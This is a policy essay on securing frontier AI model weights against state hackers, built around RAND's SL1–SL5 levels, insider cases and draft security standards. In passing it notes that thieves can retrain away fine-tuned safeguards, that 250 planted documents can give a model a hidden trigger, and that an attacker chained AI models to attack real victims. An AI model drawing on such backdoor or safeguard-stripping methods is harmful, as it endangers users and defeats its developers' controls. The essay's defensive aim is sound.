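# Policy levers for protecting advanced AI model weights from state-level attackers

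## Model weights, state-level attackers and the levers available

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the output becomes useful. What the trained model can do depends on them. The developer keeps the weights as a set of files, and anyone who has the files can run the model and change it.

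Developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. They do this for commercial reasons. Governments also have reason to want the weights kept private, because a model that is good at hacking or biology could do a lot of damage in the wrong hands. The hardest thieves to stop are state-level attackers, meaning intelligence or military services, or groups they direct, with large budgets, human agents and knowledge of undisclosed software flaws. A policy lever is any rule, condition, payment or commitment that changes what a developer gains or loses by securing its weights against these attackers.

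Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study published by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. It sorts attackers into five classes and defines a level of protection to match each.

### What a thief gets

RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of training computation at roughly fivefold a year. Current models presumably cost a good deal more to train, though costs rise more slowly than computation because computation also gets cheaper. A rival who stole a model's weights would have the trained model without needing the chips, data and researchers required to train it.

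Frontier models take up terabytes, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer two terabytes in about four and a half hours. Capping the outgoing bandwidth of machines that hold weights would slow the copying. At one megabit per second, the same transfer would take six months. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought they were incredibly useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would ruin legitimate use. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never find out.

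To run the stolen model, the thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Serving millions of customers would take a great many chips, but an intelligence service that wants the model for its own analysts or hackers doesn't need to do that.

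Safeguards make a commercial model refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon. Some of them come from fine-tuning, a late round of training that changes the weights. The others are software and people around the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, logs, and staff who close abusive accounts. A thief who copies the weights gets the fine-tuning but not these other safeguards. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that whoever holds the files can remove the effects of fine-tuning with further training. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, says companies frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed so that its evaluators can measure dangerous capabilities thoroughly. This testing only makes sense if the capabilities remain without the safeguards.

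The developer also cannot recall a stolen model. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, of one of the best models of its day leaking irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in.

### Theft, open release, distillation and stolen methods

Some developers publish their models' weights. Once anyone can download a model, guarding the remaining copies achieves nothing, so the levers discussed here concern closed-weight models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Whether a particular model should be open is a separate decision, which RAND would base on whether the model's risks justify controlling access.

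Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. The copier sends the target a very large number of questions, usually through the ordinary paid interface, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. This reproduces some of the original's ability without access to its files. Nevo and colleagues list distillation among their attack methods because they set out to cover mimicry as well as theft, but the defences against the two have little in common. Against distillation, a developer limits accounts and watches for odd patterns of questions. However well it secured its servers, others could still copy some of its model's ability this way for as long as it sold access.

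A thief may also go after algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model. Securing the weights does little to protect these insights, some of which are short enough to pass on in a phone call. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a stolen weight file works at once, while a stolen method can improve every later model, but only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it.

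### RAND's five attackers and five levels

The study defines its classes of attackers by their resources. "OC" stands for operational capacity, and each class can do everything the classes below it can.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Who this includes | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
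| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading states' routine operations | SL4 |
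| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

Insiders are hard to categorize because a disgruntled researcher doesn't have a million dollars and may be a poor hacker, but already has access. Nevo and colleagues group insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

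SL2 is comparable to the security of a well-run office. The building has guards and a visitors' log, staff sign in with hardware keys, and the weights are kept on servers and never on laptops. These measures stop opportunistic attackers looking for any poorly secured target. They don't stop an employee, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

SL3 is more like a bank, which assumes that one of its own clerks might steal. Opening the vault therefore takes two people, and the clerks serve customers through a window. For weights, this means that few people have access, and they work through a restricted software interface instead of using the files freely.

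An SL5 facility most resembles a site that handles top-secret intelligence. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving users. Nobody enters unsupervised, and strict rules on moving data prevent even approved staff from carrying much of it out of the room. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* outlines how such a site would look while the model is in use, with links that physically carry data in only one direction, fixed software, and very restricted entry.

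In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible", and Nevo and colleagues thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop. The later data-centre design relies on proven technology, and its designers think developers could build it today. The two positions are compatible, because the design gives up most of the convenience of a commercial service and its designers recommend it for national security work, emergency response and pilots. A first detailed set of requirements for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

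To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of gaining access to weights, and had the experts score how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definitions reflect this disagreement. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attacker, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND also states that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An official can treat the lower levels as settled practice, but the upper two are informed judgement, which is a reason for caution before copying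 them into law.

### Why a state is a different kind of opponent

Some of the 38 methods are open only to states, so a state differs from a criminal gang in more than money, which the table alone might not make clear. The study's summary gives the number of these methods as about a dozen, while its scoring chapter gives it as eight.

The first risk is insiders. States employ officers to recruit people through bribery or extortion, or to get their own candidates hired. Better software does little to stop someone the company has authorised. Governments usually address this risk with security clearances. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, thinks clearances are too slow for AI companies, which also employ many foreign nationals they could not replace.

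States can tamper with equipment before it reaches the customer, or work through a supplier. From SL4 upwards, RAND therefore advises against relying on software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and recommends purpose-built hardware to enforce the limits there. This may mean setting up data centres differently from the start.

They also hold stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Ordinary security depends heavily on installing updates promptly, but a maker can't issue an update for a flaw it hasn't found. It helps to have several barriers that fail independently, and the benchmarks specify two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

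State-level attackers can also send agents in person. Their methods include slipping past guards, picking up the signals that equipment gives off and, at the extreme, armed break-in. A company with excellent network security is still vulnerable if its loading dock is poorly secured, because securing one route does not close another.

The usual ways of rating a defence are misleading for two further reasons. Security teams often ask what an attack would cost, for example $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit for a web browser. A state has typically paid for such tools already and uses them many times, so one more operation costs it far less. States can also try repeatedly. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a defence stops 95% of such operations and the same company faces 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least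 one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Public estimates of the threat from state-level attackers are uncertain. In 2023 the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Many of the national security experts in the study said that the vast majority of top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on publicly known cases will be too low.

### The levers and who holds them

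Four US government bodies matter most for what follows. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which technologies need an export licence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, is the government's main point of contact for AI companies and had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and defends military networks, has an AI Security Center that works with industry. The Pentagon, as a customer, can write security conditions into its contracts.

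CAISI has been an unsteady partner. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and its director took over in April 2026 and resigned three months later, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of CAISI's senior officials were about to move to the White House.

Official names have changed too, though the security rules have not. An order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that the new term covers the same technologies and that agencies need not revise older documents. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) objects that the term invites confusion, because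 researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms people at everything. CAISI now appears in the press as CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Official papers also call the Defense Department the Department of War, and in November 2026 it renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

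| Lever | Who holds it | Penalty, reward or help | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | The developer's own leadership | Self-imposed penalty: holding a model back | The decision to train or release a model once it reaches a set level of dangerous ability |
| Legal duties | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Penalty: fines and liability | What poor security costs the developer |
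| Export controls | BIS | Penalty: refused licences, fines, prosecution | Transfers of weights abroad, and foreign nationals' access to them at home |
| Procurement | The Pentagon and other agencies that buy AI | Reward: contracts for those who qualify | The systems that serve government customers |
| Permits, land and power | Federal, state and local authorities | Reward: speed and lower cost | The building of data centres |
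| Direct government help | NSA, CAISI and other agencies | Help: threat intelligence, testing, funding | What a company cannot learn or build alone |

The US government has so far shown interest in the last row. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on a June memorandum, offers partnerships to "willing" companies to secure advanced AI against global threats. An essay from IFP, a Washington think tank, goes further and proposes a national sprint towards SL5. Thiergart would also reward developers that reach a given security level, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations.

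Whether to penalize companies or help them depends partly on the security level an official is aiming for. Nevo and colleagues thought a company could take most of the measures they called urgent in 2024, such as cutting the number of people with access to the weights, within about a year if it made them a priority. For those measures, a penalty or a reward can work by itself. But RAND expected companies to need the national security community's help to reach SL5, so a fine for missing SL5 in 2024 would have punished every developer for failing to do something none of them could do.

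## How well weights are protected now, and whether companies' own incentives suffice

Policy levers are needed only if developers protect their weights too poorly today and won't fix that on their own. There is little public evidence on whether current protection is adequate. Outsiders see little of what state-level attackers do, and most known incidents at AI companies involve things other than weights.

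### No confirmed theft so far

As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The report presumably doesn't count the leaks at Meta and Mistral as theft. It mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including one in which intruders got into Microsoft's email systems.

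The absence of publicly known thefts is less reassuring than it sounds, because a theft can go unnoticed or stay secret. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each had a 10% chance of losing their weights every year for three years. Over those 15 developer-years, the probability of no theft at all would be 0.9^15, or about 21%. If half of all thefts stayed secret, the probability of no publicly known theft would rise to 0.95^15, or about 46%. A yearly risk of 10% therefore fits the public record quite well. Much higher risks fit it less well. At 30% a year, with half of thefts still staying secret, the probability of no publicly known theft would be about 9%.

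Some of the reported incidents came close to the models. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was offering only in a limited release. The newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* says they got in on launch day through access Anthropic had given to a contractor. This kind of access lets people use a model until the company cuts them off, which is much less valuable than having the weights. Still, a state could exploit a careless contractor just as easily.

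### China's record and its motives

There is little doubt that China can steal from American technology companies. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) described two decades of Chinese hacking to a commission that advises Congress. He leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. His examples include the Titan Rain attacks on the US government and defence contractors more than twenty years ago, and Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from large technology companies in 2009. Around 2015, some people hoped China would stop hacking for commercial gain. Lohn hears less of that optimism now, and thinks the Chinese Communist Party treats hacking as one of several ways to acquire American technology.

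Lohn is less sure how much China wants the weights. American companies are racing to build the most capable system at any cost, but Lohn thinks China wants the widest reach, and it offers free models good enough for many uses. China blocks American AI services at its border. It also has reasons to distrust foreign models, because developers can build their worldview or a hidden trigger into them. Lohn cites research in which 250 planted documents were enough to create such a trigger.

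States now have more reason to break into AI companies. The best models have started to give an advantage in hacking, so a security service could use one immediately. Mythos wasn't open to the public when Lohn testified, and he argued that China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. Companies with such models also hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, which a thief might want more than the weights.

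Lohn's point about Mythos implies that the models that most need protection are likely to attract the most determined thieves. A state that wants the abilities of a widely sold model can pay for access or copy some of them by distillation, which all three leading American developers have accused China of doing. Chinese models have also tended to trail the American leaders by only about half a year, so stealing weights takes a lot of effort for a short lead. But when a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous, a state can't buy access or distill it, and theft becomes relatively more attractive.

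AI may also make the attackers better. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, using Anthropic's technology, to attack real victims with ordinary tools. The models could try many approaches, which worries him because modern security relies on layers so that no single one has to hold, and an attacker that keeps probing may find the holes in all of them. RAND's higher levels depend on this kind of layering. For now, though, Lohn calls the boost to China's intrusion ability "more hypothetical than realized".

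Because his testimony relies on public sources, it establishes China's capability and a plausible motive but contains no evidence that China has tried to take a particular developer's weights.

### Insiders, and the recording device at OpenAI

Court cases give more detail than reports of hacking, and the best-documented ones concern employees. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with four counts of trade-secret theft. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* reports that Ding had access to confidential information about Google's supercomputing data centres and, according to prosecutors, began uploading hundreds of files to a personal account about two years before the charges. Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese company offered him the post of chief technology officer. He also founded a Chinese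 start-up. A colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at the office so that he seemed to be there while he was in China. Three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors as a chief executive.

The files in that indictment concerned data centres, not model weights. The case matters here because the uploads apparently went on for so long at one of the world's largest technology companies.

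States have recruited employees of American technology companies before. In 2022 a court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics. A second former Twitter employee faced similar accusations but left the country before prosecutors could charge him.

Saudi Arabia also comes up in the latest case, but the link to a state is much weaker than early headlines suggested. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting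 recording device in company offices*. He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

In October, prosecutors suggested that a foreign government might be involved, but did not charge Alfozan with working for one. They told the court that he was often in touch with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They also wrote of "what appears to be considerable support from a foreign government", according to the filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* adds that the Saudi consulate offered to cover his bail, and that investigators reported searches in an OpenAI tool about meetings with a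 Saudi ministry and with Humain, the Saudi state's AI company. Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

By late November the suggestion of espionage was much weaker. Prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

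But the investigation isn't over. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. The defence had described the concession more narrowly, as "no new evidence" for the theories of theft and foreign agency. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC's coverage, reports that prosecutors said the defence's request for release wrongly presumed the investigation was complete. The trial is set for 20 January, though Alfozan's lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

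Officials have still used the case as a warning. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited it in an interview in which he called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities". Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call this case state-sponsored. An official writing a threat assessment should likewise treat it as an alleged insider case whose motive has not been established.

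The case does show a gap in physical security, since the conference room had no camera when the device went in. According to the complaint described in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. A recorder in a meeting room picks up research plans and algorithmic insights rather than weights. But employees found the device within about two days, and the company then installed a camera, traced the device with help from its own AI models and called the FBI.

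### What level developers have reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is too low to stop nation-states. The estimate is the newsletter's judgement of the companies as a group, so an official can't use it to determine how secure any one company is.

Bengio and colleagues find that security varies across the industry, with some developers committing to protect weights against crime syndicates and insiders and others making no public security commitment. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

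Developers' descriptions of their own security are hard to convert into RAND's levels. Anthropic calls itself "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", as quoted in the forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. That description could be true of a company whose weights any competent intelligence service could steal. Critics also doubt what developers publish about future security levels. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, says there is no reason to think Google DeepMind's security plans are credible, since they lack detail and any mechanism of accountability.

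Outsiders cannot currently determine how well companies protect their weights. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and that no standardised external audits exist. SL3 is a fair working assumption for the leading companies. If it is wrong, their actual security is more likely to be lower than higher, because a company that falls short of SL3 has no reason to announce it. The insider cases add some doubt, since SL3 should already stop a single employee. However, neither the indictment nor the complaint describes an employee reaching weights, which a company may guard much better than its meeting rooms or data-centre documents.

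If the leading developers are at SL3, the next step is SL4. Bengio and colleagues expect closing the security gaps to require substantial spending on hardware, software, staff and buildings. Companies could make some improvements fairly quickly with a coordinated effort, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. A developer that waits for the first confirmed theft before starting this work would remain exposed in the meantime.

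### The argument over commercial motives

Developers have a financial reason to protect their weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and they are most of what a developer has to sell. Companies also know their own systems better than a regulator does, and can judge which precautions would slow research for little gain. On this view, developers will buy about the right amount of protection on their own, and a government that orders more will mainly add paperwork. OpenAI's quick response to the recorder is consistent with that.

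The argument works best for thieves who would draw away the developer's customers, such as a criminal who publishes the weights or a rival who sells access to them. An intelligence service may instead run the model for its own hackers and never sell anything. The developer then keeps its customers and may never learn of the theft, in which case its reputation doesn't suffer either. Bengio and colleagues point out that a malicious holder wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a model's developer. The people a stolen model harms have no say in how much the developer spends on security. This may be part of why companies would stop around SL3, which roughly covers the thieves who threaten their income.

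Competition further weakens companies' incentive to protect weights, because isolated networks and restricted access slow down a developer's researchers and let rivals that skip these measures release first. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* argues that SL3 suits current models and that real assurance would take SL5, the highest level. But it advises even a safety-focused company against adopting SL5 alone, partly because less safe companies would then rush ahead of it. If even critics of the companies accept this reasoning, boards that answer to shareholders are unlikely to reject it.

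A developer that wants to protect itself may also spend too little because it underestimates how often states will try to attack it. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies don't have governments' access to classified threat intelligence. Lohn describes many of these companies as relative upstarts with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage, and says their business often depends on giving access to enormous numbers of people.

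Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Defenders of the commercial motive can reasonably argue that this short lead limits the public harm from theft. If anyone will be able to download a comparable model next year, a theft brings the danger forward by months rather than creating it. But the short lead also limits the developer's loss, because a thief who sells access can undercut the developer only until free models catch up. Theft is therefore less serious, but it doesn't follow that companies bear most of the harm.

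### A test, with an invented developer

Both sides are really making claims about a few quantities, and it helps to write these down. A developer that looks only at its own interests will upgrade its security if:

(fall in yearly theft probability × its own loss from a theft) + (value of levers × chance that non-compliance is detected) ≥ yearly cost of the upgrade

The first bracket is the commercial motive, and the second is what government, customers or the company's own commitments add to it. "Value of levers" means everything the developer would forfeit if caught without the upgrade, for example through fines or a lost contract. The incentive gap is the yearly cost minus the first bracket, which is the amount the levers have to supply.

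An imaginary developer has yearly revenue of $20 billion and a 40% margin, or $8 billion in profit. It is at SL3 and is considering SL4. Every figure in this example is invented and serves only to compare levers on the same basis.

| Invented figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion |
| Yearly margin at 40% | $8 billion |
| Yearly cost of moving from SL3 to SL4 | $1.5 billion |
| Part of that cost that is business lost to rivals that do not upgrade | $0.5 billion |
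| Yearly chance of theft at SL3 | 10% |
| Yearly chance of theft at SL4 | 4% |
| Loss to the developer from a theft | $10 billion |
| Loss to society from a theft, the developer included | $100 billion |

Upgrading to SL4 lowers the risk by six percentage points. Some risk remains because SL4 isn't meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations. The reduction is worth $0.6 billion a year to the developer (0.06 × $10 billion), but the upgrade costs $1.5 billion a year. This leaves an incentive gap of $0.9 billion a year, so the developer won't upgrade without policy levers. The same reduction is worth $6 billion a year to society (0.06 × $100 billion), which is four times the cost.

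The developer could afford the upgrade, which would take just under a fifth of its margin, but it declines because most of the benefit would go to others.

Dividing the upgrade's cost by the fall in risk gives $1.5 billion ÷ 0.06, or $25 billion, so the upgrade is worth buying for anyone who would lose more than that from a theft. For commercial motives to suffice, the developer's own loss must exceed $25 billion, which is about three years of its entire margin. It could, because investors may value a fast-growing company at many times its yearly profit, and news that its best model had leaked could wipe out that much value. But an undiscovered theft would not have this effect, and an intelligence service would try to keep its theft secret. Someone who thinks the government should stay out because stolen models do little harm would have to put society's loss below roughly $25 billion.

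In this example, better information helps but does not make the upgrade worthwhile for the developer. Suppose the developer has seen no secret intelligence and wrongly believes that the upgrade would cut its risk only from 5% to 2%. It then values the upgrade at $0.3 billion. A government briefing that corrected the mistake would raise this to $0.6 billion, still well short of the cost. The upgrade would be justified on commercial grounds alone only if it cut the risk by 15 percentage points, which is impossible when the risk starts at 10%. Society would gain from a cut of as little as 1.5 points.

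The $0.5 billion of lost business goes to rivals, so society as a whole loses little or none of it. The developer wouldn't lose it either if rivals also had to upgrade. Its cost would then be $1 billion, and its incentive gap would fall from $0.9 billion to $0.4 billion. A requirement that covers every competitor therefore closes more than half of the gap without any fines or subsidies, while a policy that applies to only one company has to make up the full $0.9 billion.

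Detection matters just as much, because a developer discounts a penalty or reward by the chance that anyone will notice what it actually does. With the same invented figures, the levers would need to be worth this much per year:

| Chance that non-compliance is detected | If rivals do not upgrade | If all rivals upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.0 billion | $0.44 billion |
| 50% | $1.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
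| 30% | $3.0 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 10% | $9.0 billion | $4.0 billion |

In the worst case, a penalty would have to exceed the developer's whole yearly margin. Few legislatures would enact a penalty that large, and few courts would enforce it. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% cuts the necessary penalty by four fifths. To detect violations that often, an inspector needs a written description of what SL4 requires and enough access to see whether the developer meets it.

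## Writing a security standard and checking that it is met

Two 2026 texts turn RAND's security levels into written requirements, one for SL3 and one for SL5. There is no equivalent text for SL4, so an official who wants developers to move from SL3 to SL4 will have to write part of the standard.

### The SL3 framework and the SL5 standard

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, the individual safeguards a company must have in place. RAND adapted them from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. They address 31 highly feasible attack methods, and RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. The framework came out on 25 August 2026, so no company has yet had six months to test that timeline.

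Many controls in the NIST catalogue contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. One requires two people to approve certain commands, and the organisation specifies which commands. An overlay is a document that fills in some of the blanks for a particular use and adds instructions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay of 43 controls from ten of the catalogue's families, such as physical protection, personnel security and supply chains. For the two-person control, it adds that one of the two people must hold the highest of five vetting levels whenever the operation involves weights.

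The SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, wrote this draft with help from security staff at frontier developers and from former officials. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The SL5 text has far fewer controls than the SL3 framework because version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare, mostly those involving buildings, hardware and staff. The walls, floor and ceiling of a secure area must form a continuous barrier shielded against radio signals, which is hard to add to a data centre already in use. Chip manufacturers have to include security features before they finalise a design, so a developer that wants those features in 2029 has to ask its supplier well in advance. A vetting programme needs investigators, procedures and legal advice before it can clear anyone. Later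 versions will take most of the remaining controls from existing government baselines for high-security systems.

The design centres on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, isolated "weight enclaves" hold the protected models and the few programs that need direct access to them. RAND's 2024 description of SL5 allowed an outside connection for serving users, but this draft doesn't, so a developer couldn't sell a covered model over the internet from that network. The task force mainly has in mind a company whose AI is close to automating AI research, so that most of the model's value comes from internal use. If an official applied this text to the invented developer's main product, the developer could lose most of its $20 billion in revenue. Each company also chooses the capability thresholds that determine which models the draft covers, and an official would probably want to set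 those.

### Filling in SL4

In RAND's 2024 study, Nevo and colleagues give a benchmark system for security level 4 (SL4), the level meant to stop a leading state's routine operations. They call their benchmarks preliminary and say the benchmarks only roughly achieve each level.

Both 2026 texts build on the NIST catalogue, so a drafter can compare them control by control. The drafter would start with the 262 SL3 controls and add the SL5 controls that counter methods states use routinely. Limits on outgoing data, approved software only, two-person approval and checks on suppliers look like good candidates. Metal enclosures around individual racks could probably wait for SL5. But a developer that expects to need SL5 later would save money by designing new buildings to meet its construction requirements from the start.

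The result would still depend heavily on expert judgement, so it would be sensible for officials to have one or two developers try out the SL4 text before attaching penalties to it.

### Listed controls or tested outcomes

A standard can name the safeguards a company must have, or it can describe the result and leave the method to the company. One control in a separate RAND list reads "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only." An auditor can check this quickly, but a company could authorise 900 of its 1,000 researchers and still comply. At SL4, a standard of the second kind would require that 100 professionals with a year and $10 million fail to copy the weights. That is much closer to what the official wants, but it's very hard to test.

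Specific rules work best when the regulators writing them know more than the companies following them. On most questions about AI, the developers know more. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, suggests that security against state attackers may be an exception, because regulators could specify requirements effectively by drawing on the national security community, which has experience with these attackers that many companies lack.

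The SL5 draft mixes the two approaches. Some requirements are exact, such as the one that racks processing protected models need enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across a stated range of frequencies. But the draft gives no number for the limit on data leaving an enclave. The company sets the limit so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long, and it decides how long that is. Where the draft gives no value for a blank, each organisation chooses its own. This is reasonable for companies that follow the standard voluntarily because they want to be secure, but in a law or a contract it would let a company decide how strict its own rule is. An official who adopts the text should therefore fill in the blanks or require approval of the values a company chooses.

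A good compromise is to list controls as a minimum and use outcomes where someone can calculate or measure them. The limit on outgoing data is the clearest case:

copying time = size of the weights ÷ outgoing bandwidth

If the rule set a minimum copying time of two years, the cap for two terabytes of weights would be about a quarter of a megabit per second, and it would adjust automatically as models grew. The rule has to use the size of the smallest copy worth stealing. If a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size with little loss of ability, copying them would take six months instead of two years.

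Even a perfect outcome rule for one route of theft leaves the others open. A company could fully enforce its bandwidth cap and still lose the weights on a stolen drive, so the standard must keep its list of controls.

### Scope and revision

The drafter also has to decide whether the standard protects only weights or everything a developer uses to build models. Algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and RAND's study of them covers 44 attack methods and uses a separate set of five levels. The SL5 draft covers weights, research software, and the data that goes into and comes out of models. The choice of what to protect affects construction costs. The draft's building rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on secure rooms, and how much of the directive applies depends on whether the developer also wants to prevent sabotage and the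 theft of methods.

For a first mandatory standard, I would be inclined to—

and this is a judgement call—start with the weights, the keys that decrypt them and every system that can reach either. An inspector can draw that boundary on a network diagram, which is much harder for ideas. The cost is that a weights-only standard would miss cases like the recorder in OpenAI's conference room.

Any standard will also need revision. The SL5 draft anticipates significant changes and leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance network links against a state. If a law fixes today's wording, developers may have to keep paying for measures that no longer help. But a company can't order a building to a specification that changes every year. It would help to revise the requirements for software and procedures yearly, and to give several years' notice of changes to those for buildings and chips.

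A security standard should define its key terms from the start. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points to the law Congress passed in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

### What three controls cost in research speed

Developers object to strict security mainly because it slows research. The SL5 draft describes this slowdown but doesn't measure it, and there seem to be no public figures for it.

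The cap on outgoing data limits how many users the model can serve at once. A quarter of a megabit per second carries roughly 8,000 tokens of plain text a second, at four bytes per token. If each answer arrives at 50 tokens a second, about 160 people or AI agents could receive answers at the same time. That might be enough for a small research team, but not for a company running thousands of agents. The SL5 drafters suggest keeping data-intensive work inside the enclave and sending out only the results, without the model's intermediate reasoning.

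The cap would be most restrictive when a developer trains one model at several sites. The sites regularly exchange updates that contain about one number per weight, so an uncompressed update is about as large as the model and would take around two years to send under the cap. The drafters mention carrying encrypted drives between sites once a day, an idea they call speculative, and accept that training across sites may prove infeasible.

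Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted except inside the chip processing it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of AI security, and confidential computing came fourth for importance. Current chips fall short of what SL5 needs. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the machine's main processor, and the commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

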